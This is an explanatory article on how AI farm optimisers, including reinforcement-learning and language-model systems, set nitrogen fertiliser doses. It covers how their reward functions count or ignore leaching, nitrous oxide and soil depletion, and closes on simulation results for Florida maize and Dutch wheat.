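# Side effects of AI optimisers in farm management, and lessons from nitrogen policy

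## What is a farm optimiser, and where does lost nitrogen go?

Crops need a lot of nitrogen, and shortages of nitrogen and water limit the world's harvests more than anything else. Farmers make up the nitrogen shortage mainly with manufactured fertiliser. Crops never take up all of it, and the rest can pollute groundwater, rivers and the air, so how much to apply and when is both a business and an environmental decision. Software now helps to make that decision. A farm optimiser is a computer system that chooses or recommends farm actions, such as fertiliser doses, to score well on a stated objective.

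Some of these systems calculate a dose from a model of the field. *Optimizing nitrogen management in corn production by location, management, and weather* (van Es and Marjerison, 2026) describes Adapt-N, which combines a soil and crop model with current weather data to recommend nitrogen rates for maize. Marjerison works for the agricultural software company Ever.Ag. Other systems learn by trial and error in a simulated field, and their designers have to define a good season in a formula.

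World use of nitrogen fertiliser rose from about 10 million tonnes in 1961 to almost 110 million in 2012, according to *Nitrogen Use Efficiency (NUE)* (Oenema, Brentrup and colleagues, 2015), the report of an expert panel convened by the industry association Fertilizers Europe. Through farming and industry, people now add about 150 million tonnes of reactive nitrogen to the land each year, more than double the pre-industrial rate, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Nitrogen use efficiency must be improved to reduce harm* (2025). Reactive nitrogen means the forms that organisms can use or that take part in reactions in the air, unlike the inert nitrogen gas that makes up most of the atmosphere.

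### The path of a kilogram

Suppose a farmer spreads fertiliser containing one kilogram of nitrogen on a wheat field in spring. Roots take up nitrogen as ammonium or nitrate, and the plant uses it to make protein and chlorophyll. Scientists at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, measured the crop's share using fertiliser labelled with a nitrogen isotope. *The importance of long‐term experiments in agriculture* reports that, on average, the crop took up about 500 grams of each kilogram, about 250 grams stayed in the soil, and about 250 grams escaped. The split varies between sites. *Long-term fate of nitrate fertilizer in agricultural soils* reports that plants took up 61–65% in a 30-year tracer experiment. UKCEH, the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology, gives a much higher loss figure, around 80% of reactive nitrogen, but this includes losses from transport, wastewater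 and fish farming as well as fields.

The 250 grams in the soil are mostly in organic matter. Microbes break that matter down and release the nitrogen as ammonium, which other bacteria turn into nitrate. At Rothamsted, only about 1% of the spring fertiliser remained in the soil in inorganic form by autumn. Much of the nitrate that winter rain washes out must therefore come from the soil's organic matter, which includes nitrogen from earlier years' fertiliser.

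The escaping nitrogen takes several routes, and each does its own damage:

- **Ammonia.** Some ammonium turns into ammonia gas and drifts away. It helps to form the fine particles in smog, which harm the lungs and heart. Where it settles on natural land it acidifies the soil and reduces the number of species.
- **Nitrate leaching.** Nitrate dissolves readily, and water draining through the soil carries it below the root zone towards groundwater or drains. There it contaminates drinking water.
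- **Runoff.** Rain can also carry nitrogen across the surface into streams. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *Nitrate Accumulation and Leaching in Surface and Ground Water*, mixed fertiliser into the surface of small bare slopes ten minutes before two hours of artificial rain. Nitrate in the surface flow rose quickly, then fell and settled at a low level. In rivers, lakes and seas the extra nitrogen feeds algal blooms, which can kill fish and plants.
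- **Nitrous oxide.** In wet soil with little air, bacteria convert nitrate into nitrogen gas and nitrous oxide, a process called denitrification. The nitrogen gas is harmless, though it wastes the energy that went into the fertiliser. Nitrous oxide warms the planet about 270 times as strongly as carbon dioxide, and it does more damage to the ozone layer than any other substance people still emit, according to FAO's *New UN report* (2024).

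The weight of nitrogen lost is a poor predictor of the harm it does. Most national greenhouse-gas inventories assume that soils directly emit about 1% of added nitrogen as nitrous oxide. For the farmer's kilogram of nitrogen, that means about 16 grams of nitrous oxide, which has the warming effect of roughly 4 kilograms of carbon dioxide. A single nitrogen atom can also do several kinds of damage in turn, which scientists call the nitrogen cascade. For example, it can leave a field as ammonia, land in a wood and later wash into a stream.

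### A worked balance

Farmers cannot trace labelled atoms across a working farm, so they and their regulators rely on bookkeeping. Nitrogen surplus is the nitrogen entering a field or farm minus the nitrogen removed in products. Nitrogen use efficiency (NUE) is the nitrogen removed in the harvest divided by the nitrogen supplied. Here is the account for one hectare of winter wheat over one season:

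| Item | Nitrogen (kg/ha) |
|---|---|
| Fertiliser | 220 |
| Deposition from the air | 20 |
| Seed | 3.5 |
| **Total supplied** | **243.5** |
| Removed in grain | 190 |
| **Surplus** (243.5 − 190) | **53.5** |
| **NUE** (190 ÷ 243.5) | **0.78** |

The figures are rounded, but they are close to those that Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues (2025) simulated for standard Dutch practice in *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning*. The median surplus in their simulation was 52.6 kg/ha.

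Whether 53.5 is a good result depends on the limit used. Oenema and colleagues suggest an NUE between 0.5 and 0.9 and a surplus below 80 kg/ha, but stress that the right values depend on crop, soil and climate. The field meets these targets but exceeds the stricter surplus limit of 40 kg/ha that Baja and colleagues set.

A higher NUE is not always better. Suppose the farmer cuts the fertiliser to 160 kg and the crop still yields 190 kg of nitrogen in the grain. Supply is now 183.5 kg, so the surplus is −6.5 kg and the NUE is 1.04. Removing more nitrogen in harvests than is supplied runs down the soil's reserves, and is called soil mining. The European Commission therefore treats an NUE close to or above 1.0 as a sign of possible soil depletion. In parts of rural Africa, soil mining has led to erosion and poverty. Oenema and colleagues note that a period of it may be good practice on very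 fertile soils in rich countries, because it uses up nitrogen that might otherwise escape.

Surplus is not the same as loss. What enters a field must leave in the harvest, escape, or stay behind, so:

surplus = losses + change in the nitrogen stored in the field

Surplus nitrogen can remain in soil and straw for years, and a field can also lose more than its surplus when nitrogen stored in earlier years escapes. Baja and colleagues simulated the same 220 kg/ha programme, on the same dates, under five conditions. Their loss figure combines leaching and denitrification, and the values are medians over many years of real weather.

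| Simulated field | Surplus (kg/ha) | Loss (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| Silty loam, 70 kg/ha of mineral nitrogen in the soil at the start | 52.6 | 45.0 |
| Silty loam, 5 kg/ha at the start | 57.4 | 12.6 |
| Silty loam, 100 kg/ha at the start | 54.7 | 79.2 |
| Clay | 46.3 | 0.8 |
| Sand | 78.3 | 101.3 |

On silty loam, the nitrogen loss varies sixfold while the surplus hardly changes. From clay to sand, the loss grows more than a hundredfold while the surplus less than doubles. These figures come from a model, and real clay fields may leak more than the modelled 0.8 kg/ha, but the direction fits soil physics because water drains quickly through sand. A charge on surplus, or a penalty for it in an optimiser's score, therefore targets a rough proxy for the harm.

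### One season with an optimiser

The learning systems use reinforcement learning. A program repeatedly receives a description of its situation (the observation), selects one of the permitted moves (the action) and receives a number (the reward). The reward function is the formula that produces this number, and it defines the system's goal. Over many repetitions, the program adjusts its policy, the rule for selecting actions, to increase the expected total reward between sowing and harvest.

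A real field allows one trial a year, and a bad policy would ruin the crop. Developers therefore train the program in a crop simulator, a computer model of crop, soil, water and nitrogen. *CropGym* (Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis, 2021) is an early training environment of this kind, and its stated aim is to find fertiliser policies that do less environmental damage. *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations* (2022) uses a similar setup with daily decisions.

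Baja and colleagues used a later version of CropGym to simulate winter wheat at Lelystad in the Netherlands. Each simulated week, the program receives 20 readings, including the crop's growth stage, the nitrate in the soil and recent rain, and chooses one of nine doses between 0 and 80 kg/ha. Training discourages more than four applications a season, and any application before the crop emerges or after it flowers. The simulator then moves forward a week, during which rain shifts water and nitrate between soil layers, roots take up nitrogen, and the plants grow. At harvest the program receives its main reward, which in this study depends on NUE, surplus and yield. Training ran for three million weekly steps, or tens of thousands of seasons, with randomly generated weather.

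The researchers then tested the trained program on historical weather, including that of 2020. The program received no weather forecasts, and it had already applied its usual total of 190 kg/ha of nitrogen that year when extreme rain on the day the wheat flowered hindered the crop's uptake. The grain contained only about 140 kg/ha of nitrogen. Including the seed and deposition figures from the worked balance, the surplus was roughly 73 kg/ha, compared with the program's median of 27 kg/ha across all test years.

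Newer systems replace the specialised network with a language model. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained such a model in three crop simulators. The model reads the state of the field, the available actions and the objective as text. The default objective is profit, calculated as the value of the harvest minus the cost of inputs, but an operator can change it without retraining the model by rewriting the instructions. When the model reasoned in writing before each choice, it outscored a conventional network that had the same amount of practice, including in kinds of weather absent from training.

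All of these results come from simulators. Baja and colleagues say the gap between simulation and reality is arguably the biggest limitation of their experiments. One of the 20 readings they use is the total nitrogen lost so far, which the simulator provides but a farmer would struggle to obtain.

### Side effects, externalities and untraceable pollution

An optimiser scored on profit is rewarded for saving fertiliser, because fertiliser costs money, but its score does not depend on where the nitrogen goes afterwards. A side effect is a change an optimiser causes that its objective does not count. An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. The two often coincide, as when a profit-driven optimiser raises the nitrate in a neighbouring village's well. But if an optimiser scored on a single season runs down the soil of a farmer who will work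 the same land for decades, the damage is a side effect and not an externality, because it falls on the farmer. If a designer subtracts leaching from the reward, the leaching that remains is no longer a side effect, but it is still an externality because it reaches the villagers' drinking water.

*Valuing damages and benefits of the altered global nitrogen cycle* (2025) estimates the external costs of nitrogen in 2010 at 0.6 to 2.2 trillion US dollars. The range is wide mainly because researchers are unsure how much harm a given dose of pollution does and what monetary value to put on that harm.

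Farm nitrogen is nonpoint-source pollution, which leaves land in many places at once and is hard to trace to one polluter. Regulators can hold a factory to account more easily if it discharges through a pipe, because they can measure what comes out. Four features make farm nitrogen hard to police. The most obvious is the number of sources. A river may collect nitrate from hundreds of farms, and regulators cannot tell from a river sample how much came from each.

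Because of the weather in 2020, a dose that was reasonable in most years left a large surplus. A bad outcome therefore does not prove that the farmer or the optimiser chose the dose badly, and a bad choice can go unnoticed in a dry year.

Nitrogen can also leach long after it is applied. The 30-year tracer experiment predicts that nitrate from fertiliser applied in 1982 will keep leaking for at least another five decades. Once below the roots, nitrate can stay for years more in the dry ground above the water table, and *Global patterns of nitrate storage in the vadose zone* finds that the amount stored there is still growing in most of the world's river basins. Better farming practice may therefore not show quick results. *Field-scale monitoring of nitrate leaching in agriculture* describes fields where cutting fertiliser had little effect on measured leaching, probably because organic matter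 in the soil kept releasing nitrogen.

Finally, the harm depends on soil and location. The simulated sand and clay fields lost very different amounts of nitrogen under identical treatment. The same loss can also do more damage in one place than another, since one field may drain towards a drinking-water well and another towards water that nobody uses.

### An early warning

Tzachor, Devare and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities*, describe how agricultural AI might make this kind of harm worse. They reason partly from the history of farm technologies that aimed at yield but also brought new pests, pollution and a loss of biodiversity. They expect such damage to be hard to avoid if AI intensifies farming further while yield takes priority over ecology.

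They also describe a failure at scale. If the same algorithms irrigate, fertilise and inspect a single crop variety over a very large area, one model error or a set of badly calibrated sensors could cause excessive fertilisation across all of it, damage soil life and put harvests at risk. The worry has some logic. When a thousand farmers each misjudge the dose by 20 kg/ha, some apply too much and others too little, so the errors largely cancel across a catchment. A shared model that sets the dose 20 kg/ha too high adds an extra 20 kg to every hectare it manages.

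The article is a peer-reviewed perspective that warns of possible harms. It reports no experiment and no case in which an AI system over-fertilised a region. Its two scenarios call for different remedies. In the first, the optimiser works as designed but has the wrong objective, so a better reward function could help. In the second, the objective may be sound, and the protection has to come from testing and monitoring. Tzachor and colleagues propose trying new systems first in closely supervised "digital sandboxes", small sites where a faulty model can spoil only a few fields.

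## Do farm optimisers count runoff and soil damage in their objectives?

Developers score most farm optimisers on the value of the crop and the cost of growing it. Some research systems also penalise nitrate leaching, and one group's work penalises nitrous oxide emissions. None of the systems below has a separate term for surface runoff or ammonia, and only the Dutch wheat program of Baja and colleagues penalises soil depletion.

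### The target of conventional advice

Long before machine learning, agronomists based nitrogen doses on the economic optimum nitrogen rate, the dose at which one more kilogram of nitrogen just pays for itself in extra crop. Researchers find it by applying different doses to neighbouring plots and fitting a curve to the yields, usually a quadratic or a curve that rises and then levels off. Newer methods predict the optimum for a particular site from soil, weather and management data. In *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement*, Arya, Soale and Moradi Rekabdarkolaee (2026) observe that most statistical and machine-learning work still aims at either yield or this optimum. Better prediction therefore mostly improves accuracy without changing the objective.

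An invented example shows what the target leaves out. Suppose the maize yield Y, in kg/ha, depends on the nitrogen dose N like this:

Y = 5,000 + 60N − 0.15N²

One more kilogram of nitrogen then adds 60 − 0.3N kilograms of grain. *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses prices of $0.158 per kilogram of maize and $0.79 per kilogram of nitrogen, so a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of maize. Profit is highest when 60 − 0.3N equals 5, which is at 183 kg/ha, a little below the 200 kg/ha that would maximise yield.

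This calculation leaves out where the nitrogen goes. Suppose a quarter of the last kilogram applied leaches, and each leached kilogram does harm worth 25 kg of maize. The effective price of nitrogen then rises from 5 to 11.25 kg of maize, and the best dose falls to about 163 kg/ha. If the harm is worth 150 kg of maize per leached kilogram, the best dose is 58 kg/ha. Both valuations come from published reward functions described below.

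The calculation also assigns no cost to the nitrogen that the soil supplies. The 5,000 kg/ha that this field yields without fertiliser depends on the soil's nitrogen reserves, which the farmer may have to replace one day.

### Yield minus fertiliser

The CropGym reward of Overweg and colleagues is close to the economic optimum in spirit. Each week the program receives:

reward = grain growth − grain growth of an unfertilised crop − β × fertiliser applied

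All three quantities are in kg/ha. Subtracting the growth of a simulated unfertilised crop removes much of the effect of the weather. β is how many kilograms of extra grain a kilogram of fertiliser must produce to be worthwhile. Overweg and colleagues say that a β of about 1 reflects a Dutch farmer's own costs, and that policies with less environmental impact need a higher value. They used 10 in their experiments.

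Setting β above the market price of fertiliser works like an input charge, a tax on fertiliser bought or applied. The charge per kilogram is the same on clay as on sand, which leaks more.

### Subtracting leaching

Several American groups train their programs in DSSAT, a widely used crop simulator that calculates nitrate leaching every day. Designers can therefore include a side-effect penalty, a term subtracted from the reward to discourage a side effect. The formula used by Tao and colleagues is:

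daily reward = −w₂ × nitrogen applied − w₃ × irrigation water − w₄ × nitrate leached

On harvest day the program also receives w₁ × yield. Tao and colleagues tested five sets of weights. Four had no leaching penalty, and each represented profit under a different price scenario (normal prices, free water, free nitrogen, or nitrogen at double the price). In the fifth, the yield weight w₁ was 0.2 and the leaching weight w₄ was 5, so each kilogram of leached nitrate cancelled out the reward for 25 kg of maize.

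Other studies use very different values. In *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*, a kilogram of leached nitrate cancels out just one kilogram of plant matter. There is a further penalty for exceeding a total nitrogen allowance. The study reports results for several fixed doses on unirrigated maize in Florida, which show how little the leaching term matters at that weight:

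| Nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | Nitrate leached (kg/ha) | Points lost to leaching | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 46 | 4.6 | 430.7 |
| 80 | 65 | 6.5 | 452.8 |
| 160 | 97 | 9.7 | 493.3 |

Leaching more than doubles from the first row to the last, but the score still rises. The leaching weight would have to be about 13 times as high for 40 kg/ha to score better than 160 kg/ha. A reward function can therefore include an environmental term that hardly affects the ranking of doses.

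*Reinforcement Learning-Based Agricultural Fertilization and Irrigation Considering N2O Emissions* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is at the other extreme, with a leaching penalty of 150 kg of maize per kilogram leached, or about $24 at the maize price above. Tao and colleagues chose a weight of about $4, wanting it to be large enough to keep leaching to a minimum. Wang and colleagues tried several values and kept those that gave a good yield and the highest reward. This is a weak test because changing the weights also changes the scale of the reward. Neither group based its weight on an estimate of what a kilogram of nitrate costs the people who drink the water.

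Yang (2026) uses the same formula in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection*, giving values for the yield, nitrogen and water weights but describing the leaching weight only in words. Yang evaluates the system on profit, yield, water use, yield per kilogram of nitrogen and robustness to faulty readings, but not on leaching. Yang calls yield per kilogram of nitrogen "nitrogen use efficiency", but it differs from the NUE in the worked balance, and a farm that mines its soil can score very well on it.

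Most of the DSSAT systems discount future rewards, multiplying them by 0.99 for each day of delay. A program choosing a dose 100 days before harvest therefore values the harvest at about 37% of its worth, and behaves as if nitrogen cost 2.7 times its stated price. This adds an unintended penalty on early fertiliser to a reward labelled "profit". Baja and colleagues avoid this by giving all rewards in the season equal weight.

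The simulation also stops when the maize is ripe, so the leaching penalty doesn't count nitrate left in the soil at harvest, even if autumn and winter rain then washes it out.

### Adding nitrous oxide

DSSAT, as these groups use it, does not calculate nitrous oxide emissions. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a separate neural network to predict them from four inputs: rain over the past two days, rain over the past seven days, air temperature and the number of days since the last fertiliser application. They had 919 measurements from a research site in Michigan, and the network explained about 65% of the variation in those not used to train it.

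All the measurements came from land that had received 170 kg/ha of nitrogen, so the data could not show how emissions change with the dose. Wang and colleagues took that relationship from earlier field research:

emissions at dose N = emissions at 170 × e^(0.0073 × (N − 170))

Under this formula, emissions double with every extra 95 kg/ha. The penalty is therefore based on a prediction from one site and a curve taken from other sites.

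*Intelligent Agricultural Management Considering N2O Emission and Climate Variability with Uncertainties* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) sets a penalty of 100 points per kilogram of nitrous oxide. This implies a price of roughly $190 to $290 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, depending on whether the kilogram refers to the gas or only to its nitrogen. Fields emit little nitrous oxide by weight, so the penalty is small compared with the reward for grain. In one simulated season, emissions of a quarter of a kilogram per hectare took 25 points off the program's score, while the grain added about 2,260. The balance between terms matters because nitrous oxide and leaching can move in opposite directions, as they did when the same group simulated a warmer climate.

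### Caps, tolerances and target ranges

Some designers limit fertiliser use instead of penalising its effects in the objective. The optimiser must stay within such a limit, called a constraint, even if exceeding it would earn more reward. *WOFOSTGym* (2025), a simulator for annual and perennial crops, includes experiments that maximise yield under seasonal limits such as 80 kg/ha of fertiliser. *Resource-Constrained and Time-Aware Reinforcement Learning Framework for Sustainable Fertilization Strategies* (Alkaff, Basuhail and colleagues, 2025) also builds a resource limit into training.

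The cotton system in *NDRL* (Xu and He, 2025) has a similar limit. One program chooses broad amounts of water and nitrogen for a field in Xinjiang, China, and a second refines them for each application date. The second program's reward is the simulated yield, with bonuses for giving a stressed crop more than the average dose and deductions for giving an unstressed crop more than it needs. The first program incurs a 5,370-point penalty if the season's total reaches 250 kg/ha of nitrogen or 537 mm of water.

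Those limits are the amounts the control plots received in the field experiment. They reflect existing practice and aren't based on the condition of the groundwater. The reward has no term for leaching or soil, and below the limit it includes no per-kilogram price for nitrogen.

Arya and colleagues instead start from the fact that yield curves are often nearly flat around their peak, so several doses produce almost the same harvest. Their method discards doses that clearly yield less, then recommends the lowest remaining dose whose yield at the site is within a set tolerance of the best. They applied it to 49 maize trials run across eight states in the American Midwest between 2014 and 2016. On plots held back for testing, the recommended doses averaged about 215 kg/ha, compared with 280 kg/ha for a single region-wide recommendation, and the yields were practically identical.

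That comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit. The regional recommendation was the treatment with the highest average yield, regardless of cost, and an adviser using the economic optimum might already have chosen less nitrogen. The tolerance can also be expensive. Arya and colleagues found that yield losses grew faster beyond a tolerance of ten bushels per acre, which is about 630 kg/ha of maize, enough to buy 125 kg of nitrogen at the prices above. The method reduces fertiliser use, but it has no term for nitrogen losses, soil or prices.

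Baja and colleagues use target ranges:

reward = NUE score × surplus score + yield score

The NUE score is 1 when NUE is between 0.5 and 0.9, and falls steadily outside that range. The surplus score is 1 between 0 and 40 kg/ha, and falls by 0.01 for each kg/ha outside it. The yield score counts only if both of the others are 1, so a large harvest cannot make up for a large surplus.

The wheat field in the worked balance has a surplus of 53.5 kg/ha, which earns it a score of 0.865, with no credit for yield. Cutting the fertiliser to 160 kg/ha lowers the score to about 0.80, so the field loses more points for depleting soil nitrogen than it did for its original surplus. The score covers only one aspect of soil damage, the nitrogen balance of a single season, and leaves out erosion, acidification and compaction.

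### What a farmer can observe

Tao and colleagues sorted DSSAT's 28 variables by whether a farmer could obtain them. They judged 12 obtainable, including rainfall, temperature, soil moisture and the fertiliser applied so far. The other 16 included leaching, denitrification, runoff and ammonia loss.

A leaching penalty can influence a program on a real farm even if nobody there measures leaching. Tao and colleagues first trained a program that had access to every variable, then trained a second one to copy its decisions using only the twelve variables that farmers can obtain. The penalty shaped the first program's decisions in the simulator, so the second can run without leaching measurements. Without them, however, nobody can check how much leaching actually occurs. If the simulator underestimates drainage in a particular field, the program will apply too much fertiliser there year after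 year, and none of its readings will reveal the error.

Even the state of the crop costs money to measure. To reflect this, *To Measure or Not* (2025) penalises the program during training for each crop measurement it takes before fertilising.

The table compares the main objectives. The last column refers to the quantity that each system penalises or limits.

| System | Objective | Environmental term | Soil term | Observable on a real farm? |
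|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic optimum nitrogen rate | Value of crop minus cost of nitrogen | None | None | Yes: nitrogen applied |
| Overweg and colleagues | Yield gain minus β × fertiliser | Indirect, if β exceeds the market price | None | Yes, though the yield gain requires an unfertilised strip or a model |
| *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations* | Plant weight minus nitrogen and leaching | Leaching, at 1 kg of plant matter per kg | None | Nitrogen yes, leaching no |
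| Tao and colleagues, profit version | Value of yield minus nitrogen and water | None | None | Yes |
| Tao and colleagues, leaching version | Yield minus nitrogen, water and leaching | Leaching, at 25 kg of maize per kg | None | Leaching no |
| Wang and colleagues | Yield minus nitrogen, water, leaching and nitrous oxide | Leaching at 150 kg of maize per kg, nitrous oxide at 500 kg | None | Neither loss, without special equipment |
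| Yang | Value of yield minus nitrogen, water and leaching | Leaching, weight described only in words | None | Leaching no |
| Baja and colleagues | NUE and surplus within target ranges, then yield | Surplus above 40 kg/ha | Surplus below zero or NUE above 0.9 | Mostly, after harvest, with a test of the grain's nitrogen |
| Xu and He | Yield, adjusted for crop stress | None; cap of 250 kg/ha on nitrogen | None | Yes: nitrogen and water applied |
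| Arya and colleagues | Lowest nitrogen dose within a yield tolerance | Indirect, through the lower dose | None | Yes |
| AgriManager (default) | Value of harvest minus cost of inputs | None unless the operator adds one | None unless the operator adds one | Yes |

These objectives are hard to enforce. Farmers can easily record the fertiliser they apply, but it is a poor guide to harm. Leaching and nitrous oxide emissions are much closer to the harm, but on an ordinary farm they are known only from model estimates.

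### Commercial tools and language-model advisers

Commercial advice is harder to audit because the farmer sees a recommended dose but may not see the formula behind it. Estimating nitrogen losses makes sense for a model-based tool such as Adapt-N, because nitrogen washed out of the root zone can no longer feed the crop.

A tool can estimate nitrogen losses without penalising them. If a wet spring removes 30 kg/ha of nitrate, a tool that maximises profit may recommend more fertiliser to replace it. A tool with a leaching penalty would balance the value of the extra fertiliser against the risk that it leaches too. A third might leave the dose unchanged and print the estimated loss in a sustainability report. Vendors of all three could truthfully advertise that their tools model nitrogen losses. A buyer or regulator could identify the tool with the penalty by raising only the assumed harm per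 kilogram of leached nitrate and checking whether the recommended dose falls.

Who owns an optimiser also matters, because a fertiliser company, a company that sells subscriptions and a water utility would have different reasons to choose a particular objective. The account of Adapt-N cited earlier has a co-author at Ever.Ag, so it is not a fully independent assessment. Vendors' savings figures need a clear baseline, because a saving measured against a farmer's usual dose may largely disappear when measured against the economic optimum.

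Language models change who sets the objective. In AgriManager, one sentence in the operator's instructions could add or remove a leaching penalty. The person writing that sentence will usually be the farmer or an adviser, who may not drink from the wells that the leaching affects.

We can infer little about an optimiser's objective from its use of a language model. Yang uses one only to convert a description of the field into numbers, and the objective is a conventional reward formula. General-purpose chatbots have no formula for nitrogen, so their recommended doses reflect whatever objectives lay behind the advice in their training data or in the documents a user supplies.

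### Does saving fertiliser solve the problem anyway?

Where farmers apply more fertiliser than the economic optimum, a profit-driven optimiser can help both them and their neighbours, even without a separate environmental term, because cutting the excess saves money and reduces nitrogen losses. Baja and colleagues cite research in which more than half of the Dutch winter wheat fields studied had a nitrogen surplus above 80 kg/ha. In their own simulation, a benchmark that knew the whole season's weather in advance used 18 kg/ha less nitrogen than standard practice and lost about 7 kg/ha less, for the same median profit.

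Cutting fertiliser use benefits both profit and the environment only until the rate falls to the most profitable level. Cheap fertiliser raises that level and also means that farmers lose little by exceeding it. In the maize example, applying 200 kg/ha instead of 183 reduces profit by only about $7 per hectare, or 0.4%.

The program that Baja and colleagues trained on profit applied a median of 290 kg/ha of nitrogen, compared with 220 in standard practice. Its profit formula used prices of €20.49 per 100 kg for fertiliser and €181.67 per tonne for wheat, so a kilogram of nitrogen cost as much as 1.1 kg of wheat. The fertiliser price looks like that of a product such as calcium ammonium nitrate, which is only about 27% nitrogen. If so, a kilogram of actual nitrogen costs around €0.76, or as much as about 4 kg of wheat, and the formula used roughly a quarter of the real price. Confusing the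 weight of fertiliser with the weight of nitrogen may therefore explain part of the excess.

Uncertain weather also raises the most profitable dose of nitrogen. Suppose each kilogram adds 20 kg of maize until the crop has enough, and nothing after that, and that the amount the crop needs varies from year to year. One more kilogram costs $0.79 and brings in $3.16 in years when the crop can use it, so it is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 25%. The most profitable dose is therefore enough for three years out of four, and in most years some of it is left over. If the price of nitrogen halves, the best dose is enough for seven years out of eight. This follows from maximising average profit, without any aversion to risk, so an optimiser trained on average profit over thousands of simulated seasons would learn to apply the same surplus. Better forecasts and later, smaller applications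 reduce the need for extra nitrogen but do not remove it.

On leaky soils, the money saved by using less fertiliser can be a poor measure of the public harm avoided. *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations* simulated maize in Iowa and Florida. In Iowa, leaching before harvest was 0.11 kg/ha at nitrogen doses of both 160 and 280 kg/ha. In Florida, raising the dose from 40 to 160 kg/ha added 51 kg/ha of leaching. A kilogram of fertiliser has the same market price in both places, so an optimiser that only maximises profit doesn't account for the greater harm to neighbours in Florida.

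Pursuing profit can also lead farms to apply too little nitrogen. Baja and colleagues cite a study of 2,300 wheat farms on light soils in Poland, where strategies that kept the farms profitable generally required soil mining, which means removing more nutrients than are replaced. An optimiser that cuts fertiliser on such land would raise this year's profit and nitrogen use efficiency but reduce later harvests.

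## What happens in simulation when losses are penalised?

A penalty for lost nitrogen made almost no difference in a simulation of Florida maize, because a program trained only on profit had already cut most of the leaching. In a simulation of Dutch wheat, the same penalty cut losses by just under a quarter, but the program achieved this partly by depleting the nitrogen in the soil.

### Maize in Florida

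Tao and colleagues simulated a maize field in Florida using 1982 weather. Each day the program could apply up to 160 kg/ha of nitrogen and up to 24 mm of irrigation. The researchers trained it on each of their five sets of weights and evaluated one trained policy per set. For comparison, they simulated the advice in a guide for Florida maize growers, which amounts to 360 kg/ha of nitrogen in four applications. The last two columns of the table show profit at normal prices and the reward with the leaching penalty, each calculated with the same formula for every policy.

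| Policy | Nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | Irrigation (mm) | Nitrate leached (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Profit ($/ha) | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growers' guide | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 | 984 | 338 |
| Trained on profit | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 | 1,425 | 1,673 |
| Trained with free water | 200 | 732 | 59 | 11,244 | 813 | 1,020 |
| Trained with free nitrogen | 19,920 | 108 | 6,205 | 10,865 | about −14,000 | about −49,000 |
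| Trained with nitrogen at double the price | 160 | 102 | 35 | 10,358 | 1,398 | 1,635 |
| Trained with the leaching penalty | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 | 1,417 | 1,651 |

Training on profit alone cut leaching by 83% compared with the guide. The policy trained with the penalty leached slightly more than the profit policy, and it also did slightly worse on its own reward function. The scores are easy to check by hand (the leaching figures here have one more decimal place than in the table):

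score = 0.2 × yield − nitrogen − water − 5 × nitrate leached

- Trained with the penalty: 0.2 × 10,926 − 200 − 138 − 5 × 39.2 = 1,651
- Trained on profit: 0.2 × 10,852 − 200 − 120 − 5 × 35.5 = 1,673

The profit policy does 22 points better under a formula that was not used to train it. Training is partly random and can stop short of the best policy, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the policies they evaluated may not be the best ones from training. So the gap between 36 and 39 kg/ha is probably due to chance.

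The penalty had no additional effect because fertiliser and water both cost money, so the profit policy already cut both. That left less spare nitrate in the soil and less water to wash it out. The policy trained with free water shows the effect of irrigation, since it applied the same 200 kg/ha of nitrogen but six times as much water, and leached 59 kg/ha. Tao and colleagues also trained programs that controlled only one input and followed the guide for the other. Controlling only irrigation raised the penalised score from 338 to 849, and controlling only nitrogen raised it to 1,217.

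After those savings, further cuts in fertiliser hardly reduced leaching. The policy trained with nitrogen at double the price applied 40 kg/ha less than the profit policy but leached only about half a kilogram less. Under the penalised formula, it loses 99 points for its smaller harvest and gains 58 for using less nitrogen and water and about 3 for leaching less. Only a much heavier penalty would have made that cut worthwhile. In a second simulation, of maize near Zaragoza in Spain, local farmers' usual practice leached 4 kg/ha and the policy trained on profit leached none, so there was no leaching left for a penalty to reduce.

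These results depend heavily on how the comparison was set up. The Florida guide recommends far more nitrogen than the crop needed in this simulation, and a program trained repeatedly on a single year's weather can learn when the rain will come. On a farm that already uses water and nitrogen carefully, optimising for profit alone would reduce leaching less, leaving more of the reduction to a penalty.

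Tao and colleagues also tried to train programs directly on the twelve readings that a farmer can obtain. All of these programs ended up applying no fertiliser and no water, probably because the costs arrive on the day of each application, while the reward for the harvest comes months later. The copying method described earlier avoided this problem, and leaching under the copy of the penalised policy was the same 39 kg/ha.

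### Free fertiliser

When nitrogen was free and leaching carried no penalty, the program applied 19,920 kg/ha of nitrogen in one season, equivalent to the maximum daily dose on about 125 days. The yield was only 13 kg/ha higher than under the profit policy, a gain worth about $2. Nitrate leaching reached 6,205 kg/ha.

The program gained almost nothing from the extra fertiliser but also lost nothing, so training never discouraged useless applications. The simulator still produced a normal harvest, although that much fertiliser would kill a real crop.

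A recommendation of 19,920 kg/ha is easy to notice, but a price that is merely too low is harder to spot because the resulting dose can look plausible. A farmer might well believe a dose like the 290 kg/ha from the Dutch profit program, whose formula may also have priced nitrogen too low.

### Wheat in the Netherlands

Baja and colleagues retested the leaching penalty, with the same weights, on winter wheat at Lelystad. The field had no irrigation, so the program could reduce losses only by changing how it used fertiliser. The researchers tested it on 39 years of real weather, from 1983 to 2021.

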